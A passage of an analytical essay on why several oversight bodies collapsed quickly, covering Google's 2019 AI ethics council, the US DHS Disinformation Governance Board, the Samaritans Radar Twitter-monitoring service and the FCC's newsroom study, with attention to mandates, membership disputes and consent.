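Nor would removing James necessarily have ended the matter. The blogger pbokelly (2019), in *Google’s brand-new AI ethics board is already falling apart*, quotes a Vox report that petitions were calling for the removal of both James and Gibbens, who were two of the council's three women. Dropping both, with Acquisti already gone, would have left four men and Bryson. Closing the council spared Google from judging any individual. (How far appointment rules could prevent this kind of deadlock is a question for the discussion of remedies.)

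If Google was trying to avoid offending conservatives, it failed. A week later, James (2019), in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, accused the company of giving in to "the mentality of a rage mob" and asked how it could now expect conservatives to defend it against hostile policies from the left.

The council had also done no work, and no outside group depended on it. Google gave up very little by cancelling it, because the company had promised only four meetings and a report, all within 2019.

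Finally, the objectors worked for the sponsor. The senators who attacked the Pentagon's market had power over its budget, but Google's employees had to build the products that the council would discuss, and they had won a dispute with management over Maven a year before. In November 2018 some 20,000 of them had walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment, according to Kowitt (2019), in *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts*. Executives had good reason to expect this dispute to last more than a week.

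These features reinforced each other, and we can't tell from a single case which mattered most. The fact that the council had not done any work seems to me the most important reason Google closed it instead of changing it, because a company will usually try to fix something it is already using.

### Whether James belonged on the council

AI systems fail some groups more than others, and some have misidentified transgender people. An employee who helped draft the petitioners' letter told MIT Technology Review that AI fails the same groups that Heritage's policies aim to harm. On this view, an adviser on AI ethics has to care whether those groups are harmed, and James's record showed that she did not. The employee also denied that the objection was to conservatives as such, calling James "a reactionary who denies trans people exist". The petitioners added in the letter that by appointing her,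 Google endorsed her views as worth hearing in its decisions.

James replied in an article that her critics had called her a bigot without knowing her. She is black, and in 1961, at twelve, she was one of two dozen children who integrated a white school in Richmond, Virginia, where other pupils stuck her with pins and pushed her down the stairs. She wrote of her "absolute unconditional acceptance" of every human being, and regretted that the other members had lost the chance to ask her how that fitted with her policy views. She did not explain this in the article.

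Much of this disagreement is about whether a seat on such a council is an honor or a way of getting useful criticism. If it is an honor, a person's public record matters a great deal, and giving one to James was an insult to some of Google's own staff. The case for including her as a critic depends on what she would have noticed that others would miss, and Floridi and Bryson could reasonably hope to outargue her on the rest. Google encouraged both views, since Walker wrote in his announcement that the company was "honored" to name the members and that it wanted diverse perspectives to inform its work.

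One argument for including a conservative was that the council needed credibility across the political spectrum. Google's products reach people of every political opinion, both parties write the laws that govern the company, and a council that half the country regarded as hostile could not reassure that half. Some employees made a version of this argument on the internal boards, saying that the council was probably "a political creation" and so needed conservative input, or that the appointment was at least politically shrewd. A Fox News commentary went further and argued that if James was unfit, nobody with traditional Christian views on marriage could hold a leading role at Google.

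That last step does not follow, because the petitioners complained about much more than marriage. The general argument also supports appointing a conservative, but not James in particular. Still, the petitioners never described a conservative they would have accepted, so it was hard for people on the right to tell what would disqualify someone. The argument is also very American for a company with users all over the world. Among the council's members, Bah worked in South Africa, De Kai mainly in Hong Kong, and Bryson and Floridi in Britain.

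### Whether the council was only for show

Other critics thought that the membership hardly mattered. Ben Wagner, a researcher at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, called the council an example of "ethics-washing", a superficial effort to look ethical and so avoid regulation. *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* also quotes Liz O'Sullivan, who had left the AI company Clarifai over its own work on Project Maven. She said that a company seems to be "doing it for the press of it all" when it sets up oversight with no authority to restrain it. According to the Vox report, it was unclear whether the panel would guide Google's internal decisions, but Google would certainly use it for public relations.

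If these critics were right, the public lost nothing when the council closed and may have benefited from the removal of a false reassurance. The council's design gives their view some support, since it was purely advisory and had no published right to see internal documents or learn what Google did with its advice. The speed of the closure also suggests that executives saw little need for the council.

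The complaint that the council was powerless is fairly consistent with the complaint that James's presence on it was dangerous. If a council's main effect is the impression it makes, that effect depends mostly on who its members are, so a badly chosen member is a serious fault.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was less critical. He thought such boards were "a positive step rather than a fig leaf", but accepted that chief executives would decide which advice to follow and that the real test would be what companies did. Bryson pointed to companies' self-interest, saying that they worry about liability and want to be able to show that they tried to build a product properly before releasing it. Advice can therefore be useful to a company even when nobody can force the company to take it.

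### What Bryson thought was lost

Bryson (2019), in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, gives the most specific evidence that the council had real work to do. Google had drafted an internal policy on face recognition, and the council was going to spend its whole first meeting, at least a quarter of its expected time, looking for faults in it. The people she spoke to at Google seemed "profoundly disturbed" by what the technology could do. Bryson wanted to ask whether the policy also covered other ways of learning about people, such as from their posture, their laughter or how they hold a pen on a tablet.

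She also thought that critics had mistaken a technology council for an ethics board. In her view, not every member needed to know ethics, and Google had never meant the council to have executive control. Its purpose was to bring in people whom Google would never employ. After speaking to the other members, or to people in their fields, she concluded that Google had assembled exactly the council it wanted. She believed that everyone, including the disadvantaged groups in whose name people had attacked the council, would be less safe the following month than if it had met.

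Bryson was defending a body she had agreed to join, and she heard about the plans from Google staff after the cancellation, when they had reason to make the loss sound large. But a plan to spend a day on a draft policy is concrete, and it counts against the idea that the council existed only to be announced. Nobody can know whether Google would have changed the policy. Bryson's claim about safety depends on that and on the council agreeing on useful advice, so it is much weaker than her claim that the council had a serious agenda.

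In a 2024 postscript, Bryson noted that one of her colleagues, William Burns, was running the CIA. Another, James, had left Heritage after criticism from Trump's allies, and under her successor, Kevin Roberts, it wrote Project 2025, a plan for a conservative presidency. Bryson seems to mean that James was closer to the center than her critics supposed. That may be so, but the petitioners objected to positions James had taken, and they could not have known who would replace her.

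### What experts proposed instead

Shortly after the closure, MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* published advice from fourteen people who worked on technology and ethics. Several wanted more openness about appointments. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said companies should share their criteria for choosing members and state what a board is responsible for, so that the public can tell whether it offers moral guidance or merely approves the company's decisions. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University thought the discussion might have gone differently if Google had explained its criteria and its hopes for the council. Ellen Pao, founder of the diversity group Project Include, called it a huge mistake not to tell members whom they would be working with.

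Others wanted a board with power. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights organisation, said it must be able to refuse projects, and the philosopher Evan Selinger asked for "clear and robust institutional powers" along with public accountability for the board itself. Such powers would address the criticism that these boards are for show, but they would not have calmed the dispute over James and might well have worsened it, because people care more about who sits on a body that can stop a product.

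The advice on membership conflicted. Patrick Lin, who directs an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, wanted trained ethicists at the core and noted that the council had only one philosopher. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, wanted people with direct experience of the harms. She also wanted paid community reviews of products. Gregory would have based the work on international human rights law and excluded anyone with a record of discrimination or abuse. This would have given Google a membership rule, which it lacked, but people would still have argued over whether the rule excluded James.

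Raicu also doubted that four meetings a year could redirect products that engineers constantly revise. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University complained that ethics boards are "nobody's day job" and preferred to strengthen a company's opponents. Anna Lauren Hoffmann of the University of Washington thought Google should listen to the employees who had organised. Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the same university, had no advice for Google and told readers to call their elected representatives about regulation. Adam Greenfield, a technology writer, could not imagine any panel blocking what the market demanded.

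Vox made more modest suggestions, quoted in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019). A better board might meet more often, include more of the people affected and publish specific recommendations, and Google would then say whether it had followed them and why. A company could do all this and still make the final decision.

### Who has reviewed Google's AI since

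Google had promised to find "different ways of getting outside opinions". In the years that followed, most of the publicly known regular review took place inside the company, where the Responsible Innovation team checked projects against Google's AI principles. The team had about 30 people and carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the chatbot Bard, according to Best of AI's summary of a *Wired* report. That is roughly ten reviews a week, too many for a council meeting four times a year. Outside advisers could at best have examined the policies behind them.

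A company can also easily rearrange an internal team. In January 2024 the team lost its founder and leader, Jen Gennai, and Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reported that 90% of it moved to the trust and safety department. Google said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. In February 2025 the company dropped the pledge on weapons from its public principles.

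Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a larger oversight system. A forum at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, approves the release of new models, and other reviewers examine the products built on them. An AGI Futures Council advises on the long-term risks and benefits of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Its members are senior Google managers and Alphabet directors, so it has the access that the 2019 council lacked but is not independent of the company, as that council was.

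Outsiders do have a role, mostly as testers. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, early access to its Gemini 3 model and obtained assessments from independent evaluators such as Apollo Research. Their testing is more technical than anything planned for 2019, and probably more useful for finding dangerous abilities in a model. But a tester's job is to measure, for example, whether a model can help with a cyberattack, not to advise Google on whether to sell face recognition to the police.

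In April 2026, more than 600 employees signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse classified work for the Pentagon and to create a standing ethics board, somewhat like the old council, that would include employees and evaluate military deals, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026). Google went ahead with an agreement that lets the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", and told staff that it "proudly" works with the armed forces.

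Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told *Fortune* that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists where they used to organise. Google also had more to lose by giving in to its staff in 2026 than in 2019, when it gave up only an unpaid council that was due to meet four times. The Pentagon had cut off Anthropic, a rival AI company, for refusing similar terms, so Google could have lost a great deal of business.

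That August, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. Global affairs had announced the external council in 2019 and housed the Responsible Innovation team before the 2024 reshuffle.

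## How an unexplained mandate ended the US disinformation board

Google closed its council in a dispute over who sat on it. Critics of the Disinformation Governance Board also attacked its director, Nina Jankowicz, but the board's more basic problem was that hardly anyone outside the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) knew what it was for when DHS announced it on 27 April 2022. DHS had a two-month-old charter for the board but had not published it.

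### What DHS officials designed

Parts of DHS had been answering false claims for years before anyone proposed a board. During Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the disaster agency FEMA corrected rumours about drinking water and shelters (DHS, 2022). The border agency ran campaigns against smugglers' false promises to migrants. During the 2020 election, CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, ran a "Rumor Control" website and passed election officials' reports of false posts to social media companies.

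On 13 September 2021 two senior officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), Robert Silvers and Samantha Vinograd, sent Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas a memo about how to organise the department's work on disinformation. They wrote that he could let each agency manage its own efforts, create a board to set minimum safeguards for all of them, or appoint a coordinator who would also help to plan operations. They recommended the board, which would have no role in "coordinating or overseeing operations". They advised DHS not to act as an "all-purpose arbiter of truth" and warned that the work must not even look political.

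The charter followed on 24 February 2022. It gave seats to nine parts of DHS, including the privacy and civil rights offices, with co-chairs from the policy and legal offices. The board had to meet at least once a quarter for its first two years. It would first review the department's existing rules on false information, then write guidance on constitutional limits, privacy, contracts, and dealings with companies and universities. The agencies would still run their own operations.

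An unnamed official later told Politico that the board's work was "really kind of boring", and most of the charter fits that description. John Cohen, who had helped to found the board, told Politico that one reason for it was that DHS agencies have different legal powers, for example to go undercover in online groups, and the department had no way to coordinate policy across them.

### Five days without an explanation

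DHS seems to have planned a small announcement that became confused. Politico's morning newsletter mentioned the board in its final section on 27 April, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. At a House hearing that day, Mayorkas brought up the board when a Democrat asked what DHS was doing about false information in Spanish. Ramirez Uribe and Cercone (2022), in *What exactly will new DHS ‘Disinformation Governance Board’ do?*, call his announcement "seemingly unplanned". The department also issued a statement and sent Congress a summary, but it declined interview requests.

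Mayorkas described the board differently in two hearings, linking it to human smugglers in one and to Russian interference in elections in the other, according to *The tempest over DHS’s Disinformation Governance Board* (Blake, 2022). The next day Jen Psaki, the White House press secretary, had no details about the board and did not know who Jankowicz was.

Members of Congress also knew little about the board. Representative Andrew Garbarino, the leading House Republican on oversight of CISA, complained that Mayorkas had mentioned it only in passing. On 29 April, Mike Turner and John Katko, the top Republicans on the House intelligence and homeland security committees, wrote of a "complete lack of information". Their letter cites the *Daily Mail* and Fox News for basic facts about the board (House Intelligence Committee, 2022). DHS held a call with congressional staff the same day. *DHS disinformation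 board's work, plans remain a mystery* (Seitz and Merchant, 2022) reports that, according to one participant, Jankowicz described a broad vision but gave no specifics on how the board would work with the department's existing efforts.

Critics called the board the "Ministry of Truth", after the propaganda ministry in George Orwell's novel *1984*. They were using the nickname within hours of the launch, according to *Statement of Nina Jankowicz* (Jankowicz, 2025), which would be earlier than the well-known post of 29 April. The board's official name made the joke easy, and Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, thought it did sound "a little ministry of truth-y" for a group with so little power.

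The nickname also gave people an idea of what the board would do, which DHS had not explained. Some claimed that Jankowicz planned to edit ordinary people's tweets, and others that DHS had hastily created the board in response to Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. DHS could have disproved the claim about Musk by showing the date on the Silvers memo, written seven months before the bid.

Mayorkas admitted on television on Sunday 1 May that DHS could have communicated better. He then told CNN that the department does not monitor American citizens, but Seitz and Merchant pointed out that it does. DHS has broad authority to collect data on Americans, and earlier that year it had announced that it was using social media to look for conspiracy theories that might inspire violence.

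In the fact sheet, released on Monday 2 May, DHS called the board an "internal working group" with no "operational authority or capability", whose explicit goal was to protect free speech, privacy and civil liberties. The department promised Congress quarterly reports and asked its outside advisory council to recommend how it should handle disinformation. On the same day, Psaki told reporters that the board was the kind of apparatus addressing disinformation behind the rise in migration, which made the board sound more operational than the fact sheet had described.

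None of this satisfied the critics. On 5 May Virginia's attorney general, Miyares (2022), compared the board to the Star Chamber, a secretive old English court, and told Mayorkas to disband the board immediately. He and nineteen other Republican attorneys general threatened legal action.

### The attack on the director

DHS had not explained the board's mandate to the public, so people who wanted to know what the board would do looked up Jankowicz. She had studied Russian disinformation for years, advised Ukraine's foreign ministry and written two books. She had also tweeted often, supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and posted a video of herself singing about disinformation to a tune from *Mary Poppins*. In 2020 she had said that people should view a laptop reportedly belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter as a "Trump campaign product". News organisations later verified some of the laptop's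 contents.

The first formal complaints cited Nina Jankowicz's record. *Hawley Slams Biden Administration’s ‘Disinformation Governance Board,’ Demands It Be Dissolved* (2022), from Sen. Hawley's office, is dated one day after the announcement and names her appointment as a particular concern. Reps. Turner and Katko could not quote the board's charter, so they quoted Jankowicz, once on the Hunter Biden laptop and once on Elon Musk.

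The charter gave the director less power than these complaints implied. Jankowicz would propose agenda items, supervise the support staff and carry out decisions. She could speak at meetings, but only members could vote, and the two co-chairs would approve the agenda and preside. A reader of the charter would not have taken her for a chief censor, but might still have worried about her because she would sometimes represent DHS to outsiders.

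The complaints about partisanship did have some merit. Silvers and Vinograd had warned that the work must not even look political, and the two parties disagreed about what counted as disinformation in the laptop story. Mayorkas replied that Jankowicz was a recognised authority and that he did not question her objectivity. She told NPR that she had checked her politics "at the door", like the department's 250,000 other employees. Both answers were about how she would behave, which would not have reassured anyone who did not already trust her.

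Much of the other criticism of Jankowicz had nothing to do with her fitness for the job. Politico (2023) reported that Senator Tom Cotton said she seemed "mentally unstable", and that Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she felt sorry for Jankowicz's child. Jankowicz was eight months pregnant at the time. Strangers sent her rape and death threats, and she told NPR that over three weeks she had a death threat to report to DHS on all but perhaps one to three days.

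An attack on a new body's director can do more damage than an attack on its purpose. Jankowicz was the board's only full-time employee, so her departure would leave almost nobody to do its daily work. She was also best placed to explain the board, but DHS had told her not to answer her critics online. After she resigned, she gave the clearest example of the board's possible work in the NPR interview. If a hostile government released a fake video about how to escape a city in a disaster, the board would help FEMA work out how to get accurate information to the people affected. A similar example in the April announcement would have given reporters something to write about besides her tweets.

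She also told NPR that DHS had chosen the board's name before she arrived and had not always taken her advice. Her account predictably blames others, but she conceded that "we should have anticipated this response".

### The pause

DHS officials decided on Monday 16 May to shut the board down, according to a *Washington Post* report that CJR summarises, and Jankowicz prepared to resign. The officials then announced a pause instead and offered her a way to stay. She still resigned on Wednesday 18 May, partly because she doubted that the department could do the job.

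In a statement carried by AllSides' *DHS to pause work of disinformation board* (2022), DHS said critics had "grossly and intentionally mischaracterized" the board and called their attacks "a significant distraction". Turner and Katko (2022) welcomed the decision to pause the board's work and said it had "lacked a defined mission or even direction" from the start. The board's charter did define a mission, but DHS had not released it, which gave opponents another argument against the board.

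The White House stressed that the board had never met. The ACLJ, a conservative legal group that sued for records, objects that emails show "DGB" meetings in early March 2022. Both statements may be true, because the charter also created a steering group of lower-ranking staff, and officials probably held preparatory meetings under the board's name. Some work had been done even if the board itself never met.

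### The department's account and its own papers

On 7 June, Senators Charles Grassley and Josh Hawley published the memo, the charter and several other papers from a whistleblower. In an accompanying letter (Sen. Grassley's office, 2022), they argued that the board was much more than a working group on civil liberties. They called it a "central hub, clearinghouse and gatekeeper" for the department's response to whatever it decided was disinformation.

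The papers show that the board's role grew between September and February. DHS then described a narrower role to the public in its fact sheet.

| | Memo, September 2021 | Charter, February 2022 | Fact sheet, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating the agencies' work | No | Yes, though agencies lead operations | Mentions only coordination with outsiders |
| Contact with technology companies | Each agency handles its own | The board is the department's point of contact with the private sector | The board seeks to coordinate contact with "external stakeholders" |
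| Kind of information | False information, deliberate or not | Mis-, dis- and mal-information | False information that people spread deliberately |
| Power over DHS agencies | Sets minimum requirements | Decides by majority vote, and members ensure their agencies comply | No "operational authority or capability" |

The department's main claim is fairly well supported. The charter gave the board no power to remove posts, punish speakers or run operations, and protecting civil liberties was a real part of its job from the first memo onwards. Ben Wizner of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) pointed out that real enforcement powers would have been unconstitutional anyway.

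Even so, the term "working group" understated the board's authority inside the department, whatever authority it lacked outside. An agency that lost a vote had to comply, and could appeal to the secretary only if the decision affected its own assigned authority. The charter also said that agencies "should" coordinate their funding proposals with the board in advance. The senators overstated this slightly when they wrote that the charter "required" the coordination, and the board had no power to deny funding.

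The fact sheet was also narrow about subject matter. It dwelt on foreign states, criminal organisations and smugglers. The September memo listed conspiracy theories about elections and false claims about COVID-19 vaccines and masks, subjects on which millions of Americans were arguing with one another. And the charter covered "mal-information", which CISA defines as information based on fact but taken out of context to mislead or harm. A reader of the fact sheet would not have guessed that true statements might come into it. (Silvers and Vinograd, in a footnote, had treated all these terms as names for false information, so the officials themselves may not have thought much about the difference.)

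The most awkward document was a draft briefing for a meeting between Silvers and two Twitter executives on 28 April, the day after the board's launch. He was to discuss "operationalizing public-private partnerships" and invite Twitter to join information exchanges on domestic extremism and irregular migration under the board's name. The senators did not know whether the meeting took place. The draft's listed objectives do not include asking Twitter to remove posts, but a DHS strategy document from that February describes giving companies information so they can "remove content at their discretion" under their own rules.

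How bad this is depends on how much pressure a company feels when a security department brings it a post. CISA attached a disclaimer to the reports it forwarded, promising not to treat a company better or worse for its response. Katie Harbath, formerly of Facebook, told Seitz and Merchant that platforms would "make their own call". Grassley and Hawley thought that DHS should not enlist companies to curb any speech, even false speech. This is a serious objection, and the nickname had not drawn attention to it. If DHS had published the charter in April, the stories about edited tweets would have been harder to believe and the argument over this objection would have started six weeks earlier, though the board might still have lost.

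### Objections from civil liberties groups

On 3 May, the day after the fact sheet, three groups that campaign for free speech wrote to Mayorkas with their objections to the board, even though it was meant to make his department respect free speech. The groups were Protect Democracy, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Knight First Amendment Institute. They had not changed their position by July, when the charter had been public for six weeks. When news came that month that advisers had recommended dropping the board, Protect Democracy (2022) announced that all three groups agreed, for the reasons in their May letter.

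The ACLU similarly concluded, even after the fact sheet, that DHS had not explained the "need for or scope of" the board, and said it was generally sceptical of governments judging truth and falsity. DHS already had an office for civil rights and civil liberties, which had been reviewing some of the department's intelligence reports on disinformation. Supporters could have answered that the board would set rules for the whole department, which this office did not do, but DHS officials rarely explained the difference that clearly.

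Some critics on the left feared what such an office might do under a future Republican administration, according to a press account quoted by Election Law Blog. That objection would apply even to a board with a perfect director and a well-written announcement, and the current secretary could not easily answer it with promises.

Much of the coverage left out these critics. Common Dreams (2022) complained that CNN's Brian Stelter had raised only the right's concerns and called the argument "mostly a Fox world story". Jameel Jaffer, who directs the Knight Institute, made the same complaint about the *Post*'s account of the pause. The journalist Joe Bernstein thought the board could be the target of a bad-faith campaign and still be a "horribly misconceived and underthought fiasco". That seems about right, and it helps explain why few people outside the administration defended the board, since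 those who disliked the campaign against it often disliked the board too.

### Two reviews in one August

With the board paused, its future depended on a review by the Homeland Security Advisory Council, a group of outsiders who advise the secretary. Michael Chertoff, who had run the department under George W. Bush, and Jamie Gorelick, a former deputy attorney general, led the review. On 18 July their subcommittee concluded that there was "no need for a Disinformation Governance Board", The Washington Times (2022) reported, although it had not yet decided how DHS should counter disinformation. The subcommittee could judge the board unnecessary without first settling on an alternative, though doing so looks a little convenient.

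On 10 August the department's inspector general, who audits it independently, published a contrary finding. DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Needs a Unified Strategy to Counter Disinformation Campaigns* (2022) traces the department's coordinated work to 2018, when Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen, a Trump appointee, set up a task force on foreign influence in elections. By 2022 CISA had 15 full- and part-time staff working on false information, and the intelligence office had another 15 people analysing it. No strategy covered the whole department, and the auditors warned that its agencies could not coordinate effectively without one. They attributed the lack of a strategy to how new the problem was and to constant turnover among DHS's leaders.

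The auditors recommended a strategy rather than this board, but they had described much of the gap the board was meant to fill. Their account of the events also gives the critics some support, because in 2021 CISA had turned its foreign influence task force into a team that dealt with all kinds of false information. The department's remit had therefore already widened once without much public notice.

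The advisory council voted unanimously on 24 August to end the board, and Mayorkas terminated it that day. Bloomberg Government's *Council Urges Mayorkas to End Embattled Disinformation Board* reported that the final wording said DHS had no need for a "separate" board. The council still wanted the work to continue. The Washington Times (2022) reported that Chertoff and Gorelick favoured better technology for detecting false claims that interfere with the department's jobs, but did not want DHS to police falsehood in general. Chertoff said officials "don't have a red pencil" for marking every false statement they come across.

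The council also advised that DHS "can and should" alert platforms to disinformation they host, as quoted in Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *4 outstanding questions the federal government needs to answer* (2023). The council, whose review ended the board, thus endorsed the practice that had most worried Grassley and Hawley. Herb Lin, a disinformation scholar at Stanford, doubted that a better design would solve the problem, and wondered in Stanford CISAC's *DHS plans to overhaul disinformation efforts to 'increase trust with the public'* whether anybody could make such a mechanism "tamper proof".

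### What happened to the work

The campaign against the board continued after it was shut down. Silvers had accepted the inspector general's recommendation and set a deadline of August 2023 for a strategy. In *Lankford Demands Answers on New DHS’ “Disinformation” Attacks*, published by his office, Senator James Lankford urged Mayorkas to set the recommendation aside, warning that Silvers's office would become "a de facto Disinformation Governance Board". Any attempt to coordinate work on disinformation could now attract the same charge.

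Journalists disagreed about what DHS did next. The Intercept's *Truth Cops* (2022) reported that the department was "quietly broadening" its efforts to influence technology platforms. Reason (2022) drew on that investigation to argue that the work had continued after the board ended. It highlighted a case in which DHS had alerted Twitter to accounts that people might mistake for official ones. One of these accounts had fewer than 60 followers and was labeled a parody in its profile.

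ProPublica interviewed eight current and former DHS officials, among others, and reported that the department had retreated from disinformation work beyond the board itself. Officials wrote of one project that "time is of the essence", and the department scrapped it weeks later. Jankowicz told ProPublica that DHS had "paused all the work on disinformation, not just the board". The Intercept relied largely on several years of internal papers, many of them presumably older than the board, so ProPublica's interviews are probably the better guide to the months after May 2022.

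The public also learned little more about DHS's remaining work on disinformation. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian-leaning group that had opposed the board, sued for records and reviewed nearly 1,700 heavily redacted pages. DHS had blacked out text that it had already released to Grassley and Hawley. Mayorkas had called it "quite disconcerting" that the department's disinformation work lacked guardrails. The group asked him whether the agencies, if they needed guardrails in 2022, had them now that the board was gone.

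In 2023 Republicans, who by then controlled the House, extended the accusation of censorship to the whole department. At a hearing that the House Homeland Security Committee published as *Censorship Laundering*, the subcommittee's chairman called DHS the "nerve center" of a government scheme to censor millions of Americans. The board had become the starting point of a broader account of government censorship, which was not always accurate. Jankowicz has testified that the journalist Matt Taibbi described a 2020 research project as filling the gap left by the board, which did not exist until 2022.

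By April 2025, with Trump back in office, Jankowicz was telling Congress that opponents had "derided and dismantled" government responses to foreign disinformation, and that some researchers were wondering whether to continue. She had an interest in that account, as the head of a nonprofit that works on the subject. The people involved with the board were still drawing attention. In May 2025 Senator Eric Schmitt called for the Justice Department to investigate Jennifer Daskal, the lawyer who had co-chaired it, according to MRC Free Speech America's *Initiative #6* (2025). In January 2026, nearly four years after the pause, Foundation for Freedom Online's *Biden Disinformation Czar Backs Foreign Penalties Against American Platforms* (2026) still introduced Jankowicz by the job she had held for a few months.

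## How lack of consent stopped monitoring and research programs

Critics of the disinformation board feared what it might do to them, but three of the four programs in this section were already under way before the people affected knew about them. Samaritans, the British suicide-prevention charity, scanned people's tweets without telling them. Researchers from the University of Zurich argued with Reddit users who thought they were talking to other people, and scientists from the University of Washington sprayed salt water in a city whose officials learned of it from the news. The fourth program, the FCC's study of newsrooms, had not started. The FCC planned to ask its subjects for permission, but critics doubted that the subjects could freely refuse.

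Better publicity would not have helped much in the three programs that had started. Samaritans was monitoring people who had not agreed to it, and the Zurich team had deceived people. By contrast, the senators who attacked the Pentagon's forecasting market got some of it wrong, so its designers could at least complain that people had misunderstood it.

### Samaritans Radar

From 29 October 2014, any Twitter user could sign up to Samaritans Radar. The service searched the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed for phrases such as "I hate myself", then emailed the subscriber a link to any matching tweet and guidance on offering support. In its launch announcement, Samaritans (2014) said that academic experts had helped to identify the phrases. It also cited a 2013 study that found an association between the rate of worrying tweets and the suicide rate. Such an association is weak evidence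 about whether the person who wrote a particular tweet is in danger.

The people being followed got no notice. Samaritans thought this was acceptable because the tweets were public and the subscriber could have seen them anyway. Many users disagreed because, as Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* (2016) explains, hardly anyone sees a tweet sent to a few followers in the middle of the night, even though it is technically public, but an email alert draws attention to it. On launch day a former Samaritans volunteer asked, "What if your stalker was a follower?" Some people with mental health problems felt they would have to censor themselves on a site where they had found support.

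Samaritans defended the service for nine days. *“Samaritans Radar”* (Basu and Jones, 2015) reports that critics said the service was monitoring nearly 2 million people, and that a petition called for its withdrawal. On 30 October the charity publicised an opt-out list, which could help only people who had already heard of the service. The next day it said it had tested the service for over a year.

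On 4 November Samaritans published a legal defense, quoted in Information Rights and Wrongs' *Samaritans cannot deny being data controller for #samaritansradar* (2014), a post on a data protection blog. The charity believed that it was not the "data controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. If it was, it expected exemptions to apply because "vital interests" were at stake. The blogger replied that Samaritans was plainly the controller, because it had launched the service under its own name and was running the opt-out list. The exemption was for emergencies in which nobody could reasonably ask for consent, and Samaritans could have built a version that asked for it.

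Three days later the charity suspended the service. Ferns (2014), one of its directors, wrote that the charity would consult more widely and test changes. On 14 November it apologised publicly and assured the data protection regulator that the service would not return in anything like its previous form. It closed the service permanently in March 2015, when its chief executive said the service was "not the right online tool", according to Civil Society's *Samaritans closes Twitter monitoring app permanently* (2015).

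The regulator, the UK Information Commissioner's Office, agreed with the critics on the law. Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) reproduces the regulator's letter of 19 December 2014, which concluded that Samaritans was a data controller and that the service was "unlikely to be compliant" with the Data Protection Act. The regulator wrote that organisations must use even public information fairly, and that few people would expect their words to trigger an email from Samaritans. An alert from a respected charity also carries more weight than the tweet alone. Press reports suggested that only 4% of the alerts were genuine.

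The letter cannot have caused the suspension, which came six weeks earlier. The regulator knew of no complaint showing that the service had harmed anyone in the nine days it ran.

### The FCC's newsroom study

The FCC planned a much larger study than the argument about it suggested. Congress requires the commission to look for barriers that keep small businesses out of the communications market. In 2012 the commission began to ask whether Americans were getting the local information they needed, on subjects such as health and emergencies. The contractor's plan, Social Solutions International's *Research Design for the Multi-Market Study of Critical Information Needs* (2013), covered six media markets. Researchers would analyse at least 504 television broadcasts and up to 252 newspaper issues, survey 4,392 residents and interview another 504 at length.

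The researchers also planned to interview up to 280 managers and journalists at radio and television stations. The questions covered each station's "news philosophy", how it chose stories and how biased its staff thought it was. These interviews caused most of the outrage. The plan promised confidentiality and included consent forms, so the researchers did not mean to deceive anybody.

Commissioner Ajit Pai objected that broadcasters could not freely refuse. They need a license from the FCC, and he said in an interview reported by Media Confidential (2014) that a license holder would not feel that answering was "entirely voluntary". The political scientist Joseph Uscinski describes a related fear that the FCC might use the findings to punish stations whose news it disliked. In a letter of 14 February released by the FCC (2014), its chairman, Tom Wheeler, denied any intention to regulate journalists'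 speech. He may well have meant it, but Pai's point about consent holds either way, because it is hard to refuse an agency that can take away your license.

The study's ending was also less sudden than the others. CommLawBlog's *R.I.P. Critical Information Needs Study* (2014), a law firm's blog post that is hostile to the study but careful with dates, notes that the FCC invited comments on the plan on the Friday before a holiday weekend in May 2013. It received three comments. On 1 November it announced a trial in Columbia, South Carolina. On 10 December leaders of a House committee objected to using the FCC as the "news police", as quoted in the Benton Institute's *Committee Leaders Urge FCC to Suspend Work on "Fairness Doctrine 2.0"*.

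Pai's op-ed appeared two months after that letter, and the FCC suspended the study 73 days after the letter. If a letter from a House committee counts as wide legislative attention, the study falls outside the one-month limit, so it is safer to count it as a partial case. People in the industry had known of the objection for months, and it became a public scandal in under three weeks.

The FCC abandoned the study in stages. In his February letter, Wheeler defended its purpose but said the plan might need changes. A week later he removed the interview questions, and a spokesperson promised that no later study would question owners, news directors or reporters, according to Next TV's *FCC Suspends Critical Information Needs Pilot Study*. The House committee still said it was prepared to legislate against the study, which suggests that the dispute was not only about consent. On 28 February the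 FCC dropped the study entirely, a day after Commissioner Mignon Clyburn had defended it, according to Next TV's *FCC Is Pulling Plug on CIN Study*.

The remaining critics objected to the study's purpose. Pai (2014) wrote in *Statement of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai on the Cancellation of the Critical* that in America "the government does not tell the people what information they need". That objection applies to a survey of residents as much as to an interview with an editor. It also applies to the analysis of broadcasts, in which coders would have noted, for example, whether a story about prescription drugs made patients or doctors responsible for avoiding dangerous combinations.

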